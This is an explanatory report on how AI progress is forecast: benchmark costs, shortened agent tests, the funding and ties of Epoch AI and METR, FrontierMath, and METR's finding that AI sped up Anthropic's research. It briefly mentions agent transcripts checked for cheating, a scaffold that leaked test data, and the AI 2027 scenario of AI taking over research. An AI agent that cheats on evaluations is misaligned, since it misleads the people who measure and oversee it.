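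Spending more does not guarantee a better score. Hugging Face reports that one agent on GAIA cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6%. If a forecaster changes scaffolds between models, part of the apparent progress may come from the scaffold.

### Can shorter tests give the same forecast?

Cutting the number of questions works very well for static benchmarks, which consist of fixed questions with no long chain of actions. Researchers found that HELM, a large collection of such tests from Stanford, could be run with 100 to 200 times less compute while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, reduced MMLU, a 14,000-question test of general knowledge, to 100 questions, with an error of about 2%.

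How much a 2-point error distorts a trend line depends on the score. Capability indexes convert scores to ability with an S-shaped curve, as in the formula that Ho and colleagues use, so the step from 96% to 98% represents about nine times as much ability as the step from 50% to 52%. A short test is therefore fine for scores in the middle of the scale but risky for scores near the top.

Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they have fewer tasks and each task requires a long run. Ndzomga suggests keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, and Hugging Face estimates that it cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A $26,700 bill for six models would fall to between $7,600 and $13,300.

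Shortened tests still rank agents well. For agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best short versions put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but they were much worse at predicting scores on the full test. They explained up to 90% of the variation in those scores when the scaffolds were familiar, and 65% when they were unfamiliar. The order may be enough for someone choosing which model to buy, but a forecaster also needs to know the size of the gap.

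A jump in ability would be especially easy to miss on the short test. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, earlier agents usually passed 30, usually failed 30, and passed the middle 40 about half the time, and that the short test uses only those 40. One new model passes all the easy tasks, 38 of the middle ones and 10 of the hard ones, for a total of 78. A later model passes 28 of the hard tasks and does the same on the rest, for a total of 96. Both score 95% on the short test because each passes 38 of its 40 tasks.

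Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark at major capability transitions, but a forecaster may not recognize a transition until after running the full benchmark. It would be safer to drop only the tasks that every recent model passes and keep the hard ones, even though those often cost the most to run.

Some benchmarks require the agent to train models, and no general method can shorten these benchmarks without changing what they measure. One pass through METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, which costs $140 to $840. PaperBench has a cheaper version, at about $4,200, that doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the papers' results.

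### Stopping early and sharing results

Successive halving saves money when the aim is to find the best of many options. A forecaster choosing among 16 scaffold set-ups could run each on 80 tasks, for 1,280 runs. With successive halving, the forecaster could instead try all 16 on 10 tasks, then run the best eight on another 10, the best four on another 20, and the best two on another 40. This takes 400 runs, over two thirds fewer. Flash-HELM works similarly on static benchmarks, using cheap tests to decide which models to test in detail.

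This works well for choosing a scaffold on the development set. It works less well for the final measurements, because a model dropped after 10 tasks has only a very rough score. That does little harm to a chart showing only the best model at each date, although the best model could be dropped after an unlucky start. But a forecaster who also wants to know how far open models lag behind closed ones would lose some of the data they need.

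Individual runs can also end early, when an agent seems stuck or reaches a limit on its steps. An attempt that would have succeeded slowly then counts as a failure, and slow successes are probably most common on long tasks. VentureBeat first allowed 70 tool calls per attempt. When it raised the limit to 100, Opus 5.5 passed 10 attempts instead of nine, and the total cost rose from $29 to about $33. One extra pass could be luck, but a forecaster who keeps an old limit as tasks get longer could make progress appear to slow.

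Sharing results avoids these problems, because the next forecaster gets the complete set of runs without paying for them again. A company, an academic group and an auditor may all pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish little more than a percentage. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever provides a standard format for detailed results and software to convert existing logs into it. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. That sounds too optimistic for agent benchmarks, where by its own figures shortening the test already cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5, though evaluators can both shorten tests and share the results.

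Shared results are useful for tracking a trend only if they include the scaffold, the instructions, the token limit and the model version. Full transcripts are better, because other people can check them for cheating and broken tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found from its logs that one scaffold had leaked test data, and removed that scaffold.

Transcripts can also reveal the tasks, and later models may train on them. According to Witkin, about 34% of the tasks in HCAST already had public solutions, so some models may have learned the answers. Groups could publish only whether each run passed, which protects the tasks but prevents outsiders from checking for cheating. They could also share the transcripts with a few trusted researchers, but this might exclude unaffiliated forecasters.

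Somebody also has to pay for the first test of each new model. If four groups shared the cost of running six models eight times on the nine agent benchmarks, each would pay about $53,000 a year. The groups would have to agree on scaffolds and limits before starting, and keep to them long enough to produce a trend.

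## Who makes the forecasts that others cite, and who pays for them?

Few forecasters split the cost of testing new models in this way. Most use measurements that a handful of organisations, nearly all of them American, publish for free. The nonprofits among them get most of their funding from philanthropy, but AI companies also give some of them free access to models or hire them for projects.

| Producer | Location | What forecasters get from it |
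|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US | Data on models, chips and data centres, benchmark scores, a capability index |
| METR | Berkeley, California | Time horizons and risk assessments |
| AI Futures Project | Berkeley, California | Scenarios and models of when AI could automate AI research |
| Forecasting Research Institute | US | Polls of experts and superforecasters |
| Metaculus | US | Forecasting tournaments for people and bots |
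| Artificial Analysis | US | A capability index, with prices and speeds |
| AI Security Institute | UK | Government tests of new models |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | US, with Google DeepMind in London | Scores for their own models and figures on internal use |

Organizations in other countries do some of this work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, runs a large public comparison of models called OpenCompass. But European institutions often rely on the American producers. The EU's AI Office pays METR and Epoch for technical help, and the KIRA Center, a German think tank, relied heavily on Epoch's database for a report on Germany's computing strategy.

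Where the producers are based affects what they measure. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) said that with larger donations it could track data centres in China by satellite and test the best open models more consistently. Many of those models are Chinese, so forecasters of Chinese AI had less data than forecasters of American AI.

The American producers also have close ties to one another. METR and the AI Futures Project work one floor apart, according to The Indian Express. Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, was on Epoch's board in January 2026. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped develop the method behind Epoch's capability index, also works at METR. METR has paid Epoch to help build a software benchmark. Such ties are normal in a small field and probably help these groups find one another's mistakes, but they also make the groups more likely to share blind spots.

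### Where the money comes from

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient's grants to Epoch since 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 and fees from clients, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is a little lower.

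Epoch had 21 full-time staff in 2025 and spent $5 million. At that rate, the October grant would last four and a half years, though Epoch is presumably growing.

Coefficient also gave Epoch $600,000 in July 2026 specifically for compute. By the estimates in the previous section, that would pay for running six new models through nine agent benchmarks 22 times, at $26,700 each time. The grant is worth as much as 24 UK Gateway awards, and Epoch can spend it on closed models, which the Gateway scheme doesn't allow.

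METR has even more money, having secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is almost nine times the $8 million cost of timing people on 50 very long tasks. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute.

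The AI Futures Project is much smaller and lists seven staff. As of September 2025, it had recently received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund that also supports Epoch and METR, and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project*. A forecasting group this small can have a lot of influence because it takes most of its measurements from others.

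For a new group, salaries would be a bigger obstacle than chips. Epoch spent about $240,000 per full-time employee in 2025. Forethought, another research nonprofit, budgets $4.1 million for about 13 people in 2026, or $317,000 each, in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). At those rates, two people would cost $480,000 to $630,000 a year, around twenty times the price of one pass of six models. Those averages include overheads and some computing, and a university could pay much less. But METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent rather than money. The candidates it wants can also work for AI companies.

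### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about funding from AI companies concerns FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult maths problems that OpenAI commissioned and Epoch AI uses to test models. Under the terms in Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the original 300 problems and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

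Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only those who asked. The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test.

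This matters to forecasters because a company can gain from seeing the answers even if it doesn't train a model on them. For instance, it could compare several versions of a model and release the one that scores best, which would make its point on a trend line too high. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) still accepts that OpenAI's exclusive access has reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models, and calls the failure to inform all contributors a mistake. Epoch has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, and name each benchmark's funders when it is released.

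Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a lower score than OpenAI had reported. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more compute, or tested a different subset of the problems (OpenAI's had 180 and Epoch's had 290). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3, found that the public one was a different model. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but it shows that Epoch will publish a result that is awkward for a client. It also shows that forecasters should check how a company's own score and an outsider's score were produced before plotting them on the same line.

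A 2026 audit of FrontierMath found errors unrelated to OpenAI's access. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total, according to figures on systems-analysis.ru. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose on the corrected set, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. A forecaster could therefore have compared two models using the old scores with little loss of accuracy, but could have been badly wrong about when AI would solve nearly all the problems, because a model can't reach 100% if the answer key contains errors.

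Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors because Epoch had published only 12 of the problems. The public has to trust Epoch to check its own work, and Epoch lists the audit among its paid projects for OpenAI.

### Other paid work, and free access

Epoch has other clients in the industry. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's report *AI in 2030*, which extrapolates trends in computing and model performance, and the study by Ho and colleagues that led to the capability index. DeepMind and xAI both paid for tests of their models' mathematical ability. Governments, investors and an energy nonprofit have hired Epoch too.

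AI companies seem to pay Epoch little. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, and the donations it lists for that year add up to nearly $10 million. Unless it counts some grants in a different year, all its clients together supplied a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Epoch could probably survive losing every AI company as a client, but losing Coefficient Giving would be a much bigger problem.

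METR takes no money from AI companies, but it gets free tokens from them, which it describes as "significant". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided some. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes counts the free tokens among METR's conflicting incentives and adds that several companies provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating a model for them.

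METR doesn't put a value on the tokens companies supply. At roughly $5,900 per time-horizon evaluation, testing 20 models a year would cost $118,000, less than 0.2% of its recent commitments. METR could easily pay that itself if a company stopped supplying tokens for public models. Its other research may use far more tokens.

A small academic group is in a weaker position, because $5,900 per model could be most of its budget. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives qualifying projects credits to use its models, and the company plans to spend $250 million on outside scientific research through 2027, according to R&D World. This support can make a forecasting project possible, but the company decides which projects qualify and how long it will keep paying. Forecasters must repeat the same tests year after year to build a trend line, so they would be unwise to rely on credits from a single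 company.

Some companies also attach conditions to publication. Anthropic has created three levels of outside evaluation, described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and are the only ones who need Anthropic's permission to publish.

### Is there evidence of bias?

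In September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass argued that Anthropic was indirectly funding its own safety evaluator, METR, because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Coefficient Giving and a related foundation, Good Ventures, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it. The shares do exist, and Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's valuation in May, 0.8% would have been worth over $7 billion.

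Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and that he does not benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. METR's incomplete published list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. Bass's argument would fit Epoch better, since Epoch's funding from Coefficient is direct and well documented, but that wouldn't show that Epoch had changed any result.

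A donor with shares in Anthropic gains when investors expect rapid progress. A donor who worries about dangerous AI also has reason to welcome forecasts of rapid progress, because they make the cause look urgent. Both motives would push forecasts in the same direction, so having both kinds of donor offers less protection against donor influence than it might seem. Epoch itself invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most.

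Coefficient also uses Epoch's work to decide what to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its grants on AI governance, told Epoch that expected AI timelines are a key question for the grant strategy, and that Coefficient's timelines analysis often uses numbers from Epoch's reports. If Epoch's data suggest faster progress, Coefficient may have more reason to spend on AI, and some of that spending goes to Epoch. This gives Epoch an incentive to find faster progress, even if everyone involved is honest.

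Personal relationships may matter as much as money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that many of METR's staff would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That standard is reasonable for someone certifying that a company is safe, but less obviously necessary for measuring a time horizon from public models, where outsiders can inspect the results.

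People also move between these organisations and the industry. Barnes worked at OpenAI, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work.

The producers have tightened their rules. Barnes once wrote that METR would accept donations from AI company staff, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, anyone employed at a frontier AI company. Epoch's list of questions to ask before taking on a client now includes whether it will have full editorial independence. That question was not on the list it published in June 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose any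 family, partners, close friends and former employers among the potential grantees. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend an independent reviewer or ask the staff member to withdraw. The policy doesn't cover the investments of the donors whose money the staff give away.

Donations from Anthropic's employees will soon test these rules. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at about $37.8 billion early in 2026, when the company was worth far less than it is now. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) writes that Coefficient is likely to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes, though Berger told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". METR can refuse a cheque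 from an Anthropic employee, but it would find it harder to decide what to do about a grant from a fund to which hundreds of them had contributed.

There are plenty of motives for bias, but the critics have not shown that a donor or client changed a forecast. Some evidence also counts against a consistent bias towards hype. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. AI sceptics cited this result widely. METR later estimated that the tools were by then probably speeding developers up by about 20%. Later models also improved faster than METR's original time-horizon trend, a doubling every seven months. An organisation trying to exaggerate progress would have been unlikely to publish the trial result or the original trend.

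Bias in the choice of questions would be harder to detect. Donors who care about AI taking over AI research will pay for measurements of software engineering and AI research, but may never pay for equally good measurements of nursing or teaching. The public could then get a lopsided picture of AI progress even if every published number were accurate.

### One measurement behind many forecasts

A flaw in a popular data series affects everyone who uses it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republished Epoch's scores in April, two months before the corrected version came out, and so repeated the errors.

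The AI Futures Project's forecasts draw on data from METR and Epoch. Its *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, attracted about a million visitors after its release in April 2025. *AI 2027* extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when that takeover might begin, and cites Epoch in its forecast of what would follow. Eli Lifland told Epoch that, for the project's next model, the team used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how fast AI software had recently been improving.

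Epoch runs some of the index's tests itself and takes other scores from outside evaluators and the developers. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from a charitable fund and one individual donor, yet its forecast depends partly on numbers that AI companies reported, combined by a method that Google DeepMind paid for. The method is public and has predicted well so far, so that funding is no reason to reject it. But the index and the forecast are not separate pieces of evidence for rapid progress.

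The same overlap is easy to miss in METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the scores behind this finding came from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR's 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of ability.

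Prediction markets can also depend on METR's measurements. One play-money market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, resolves according to the number METR publishes. A trader who thinks METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do still has to bet on METR's result, so the market price doesn't indicate whether the tasks are any good.

Suppose five forecasters estimate the speed of AI progress from the same data series. Each makes a separate error of about 20% in the analysis, and all five inherit another error of about 20% from the data. Averaging their estimates reduces only the separate errors, so the average is still typically off by about 22%, compared with about 13% if all their errors were separate. The average is only as accurate as that of about 1.7 independent forecasts, and even a hundred forecasters couldn't get the typical error below 20%. The forecasts would also agree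 more closely than their accuracy justifies, because they share the inherited error.

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index use largely different tests, so their agreement gives each some support. But they test many of the same models, mostly on tasks with answers that a program can check, so both could overstate progress in other kinds of work.

Forecasters who share data can also disagree about what it means. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, while many readers took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Arguments like this can expose bad reasoning, but someone has to collect new measurements to find faults in the existing ones. A small group with $26,700 might learn more from testing six models itself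 than from fitting another curve to METR's results.

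## What would more computing power still not show an outsider?

A group that tests six new models can choose only from those that companies have released. A budget ten times larger would pay for more tests of the same models. The group still wouldn't learn how unreleased models perform, how much compute and what methods a company used to build a model, or how the company uses AI in its own research. Forecasters need all of this information to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development, because the effect would appear inside the companies first.

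### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows most clearly what outsiders are missing. METR had access for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was about to slow it down.

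According to the extracts that Mowshowitz reproduces, what they saw included test scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different parts of training, the efficiency of training methods over time, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also did about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

On 5 November, METR reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that there were disagreements within METR's team. METR's overall judgement was less certain than the interval implies. It put the acceleration at around twofold on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true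 figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If that share applies to the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which fits that guess. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, though they don't explain why it lasted.

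Outsiders can't evaluate the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic removed much of the evidence on causes from the report of about 100 pages that METR had submitted, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had used. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping competitors go faster as reasons for the redactions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

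### A faster trend or a single jump?

Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration had been rising before METR's report came out. The technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training runs finished between July and October.

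The step from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's margin of error. The extra models matter more because they continue the steeper line, so the released models' scores are harder to explain as a single jump with Claude Mythos.

The philosopher Toby Ord still sees a jump in the full data. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord estimates an acceleration of only about 1.4 times.

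Suppose the index had been rising by 14 points a year, then rose 1.9 times as fast this year, or about 27 points. On METR's reading, the faster pace continues and the index rises another 27 points next year. On Ord's reading, about 7 of this year's points came from a one-time jump, so the index rises only 20 points next year. Naam uses a rule of thumb that every five points doubles the time horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, horizons a year from now would be about 2.6 times longer on METR's reading than on Ord's. If the whole acceleration was a single jump, the difference would be nearly sixfold.

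The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't check his reply without seeing that evidence.

Public data are more useful for testing whether Anthropic was just catching up with its competitors. The company's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, and METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI finds that the best public scores started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, a year and a half before the change at Anthropic. If Anthropic was late to benefit from whatever caused that, its acceleration would be weaker evidence of AI doing research.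 Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine this possibility, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but became convinced by it.

Even well-informed people guessed badly without the internal data. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risks at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After the report, he said he had been seriously wrong.

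### Hidden training compute

METR could rule out faster growth in training compute because Anthropic gave it the figures. Other forecasters have to estimate them from clues such as a company's chip supply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high. According to an account of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less.

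An error like this matters most when a forecaster tries to separate the two main sources of progress. Developers can use more compute, or they can find better algorithms and data that get more from the same compute. A common approach is to express the total gain as growth in "effective compute":

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in efficiency

Outsiders estimate total progress from test scores, divide it by their estimate of compute growth, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. Overestimating compute growth therefore makes them underestimate algorithmic progress.

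Suppose two models came out two years apart, and the older one would have needed 100 times as much compute to match the newer one. The older model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The newer one used 10^26 FLOP, but the outsider thinks it used 5 × 10^26.

| | Outsider's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model's training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Growth in compute over two years | 25-fold | 5-fold |
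| Growth in efficiency over two years | 4-fold | 20-fold |
| Growth in efficiency per year | 2-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Compute's share of progress, on a log scale | 70% | 35% |

The outsider would correctly measure how much better the model is but misjudge why. That mistake would distort a forecast of what happens if a chip shortage or an international agreement stops training runs from growing. The outsider would expect progress to continue at 30% of its previous pace, when the true split implies 65%. Even that calculation is too simple, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

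If the outsider had overestimated both models fivefold, the errors would cancel and the split would be correct, but the estimated cost of each model would still be wrong. At $2.50 an hour, the newer model's training run cost about $176 million, but the outsider would put it at $880 million. The outsider might then expect poorer competitors to take much longer to catch up.

### Hidden training methods

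An outsider who had the correct figure for a company's compute still wouldn't know what the company did with it. OpenAI recently disclosed some of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models at the end of pretraining and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8.

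Outsiders had no way to calculate this series. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to fall again. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training, but someone who saw only the rising test scores could easily have credited better pretraining.

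Kaplan's post made a similar point against using loss as a speed limit for the industry. GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A forecaster who knew all about these models' pretraining but nothing about their reinforcement learning would have missed nearly all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

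Comparing losses between companies is even harder, because companies measure loss on different texts and split the text into tokens differently. A loss of 0.9 at OpenAI may not be equivalent to a loss of 0.9 at another company.

### How companies use AI in their own research

Companies do publish figures on how much AI helps their researchers, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the increase implied if each line of code was as good as before. In every economic model he used, researchers' output more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

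In April, outsiders had even less to work with when Anthropic suggested that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had to open with the question of what the company meant. One possibility was that AI helped as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely. By October, the gain reported in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack had reached twelvefold. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

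Anthropic also reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August and took some part in over 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That forecast needs no compute, but it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading work.

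OpenAI has published more detail, and Naam relies largely on it in his case against extrapolating METR's chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work inside a company. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from capability-index scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer.

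A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at METR's current rate. If the gap is also growing, as Naam argues, the slope of the trend line is wrong too.

How quickly it is growing depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI reports that between March and October its agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks to 46%, and from 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks to 35%. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing a logistic curve through each month's results gives these horizons:

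| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These curves are very rough, because each has only two points and the 80% level lies well outside their range, but they suggest that OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks and only slightly more reliable on short ones. At a 50% success rate, the growth is slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling but not wildly different. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for predicting when a company could leave agents unsupervised, but results at that level are weaker evidence that the underlying abilities have stopped growing exponentially.

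The best reply to Naam is that OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. If researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Success rates could also rise faster than ability. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. Agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. An even mix of the two would give a success rate of 52%. If monitoring rose to three quarters of the mix, the rate would be about 66%, even if the agents had not improved.

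OpenAI could resolve much of this by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks, but an outsider without those tasks can't run that test, however much computing power they have.

The index scores don't settle the dispute either. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about a sixth faster, well short of the near-doubling at Anthropic. The companies may really differ, or the gap may come from the different periods and versions of the index.

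### Rules, company reports and auditors

OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. A legal requirement would reach companies that volunteer little. It could also standardise definitions, so that "AI led this work" meant the same thing at every company it covered. But a national law would not help forecasters who study companies in other countries, and if companies reported to a regulator in confidence, most forecasters would learn nothing. Mowshowitz favours having Congress subpoena METR's full report, which would inform lawmakers but not necessarily anyone else.

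Anyone can read the voluntary reports, and some are extensive. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing a lot that it didn't have to. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked it and said it had done more than Anthropic.

The weakness of these reports is that the company chooses what to include and how to word it. The August report said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using Anthropic's private numbers. The statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two, and METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since acknowledged, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

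An earlier report, Anthropic's February risk report, had more serious problems. METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Voluntary reports also don't help people who study a company that publishes little, or who need a number that no company has released.

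Auditors with deep access can see what companies won't publish and ask for data that nobody had planned to collect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators embedded in the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has supported the idea. The arrangement leaves out almost every other forecaster, including academics and anyone the companies don't trust. Those forecasters receive a conclusion and a few charts, and can't redo the analysis as ErnestScribbler did with METR's public data.

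A second team could check the first under the same confidentiality terms. At an annual salary of $150,000 each, four researchers would cost about $127,000 for 11 weeks, less than the chip time for a single 10^23 FLOP training run. Persuading the company to let them in would be harder than paying them. It would also help if someone other than the company chose them.

Forecasters could also gain a lot from a few numbers, such as each model's training compute to within a factor of two, or the index scores of unreleased models after a six-month delay. Anthropic's worry about giving competitors a road map is a good reason to redact training methods, but a much weaker one to withhold a compute total. Kaplan has already published an upper limit for most of the company's 2026 models.

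## Who relies on projections made by others?

Even if companies published these numbers, most people whose plans depend on AI would still need someone to turn the numbers into forecasts. Regulators want to know how many models a rule will cover, and electricity planners want to know how much power data centres will use. Some can hire forecasters, while the rest have to rely on published forecasts.

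### Clients

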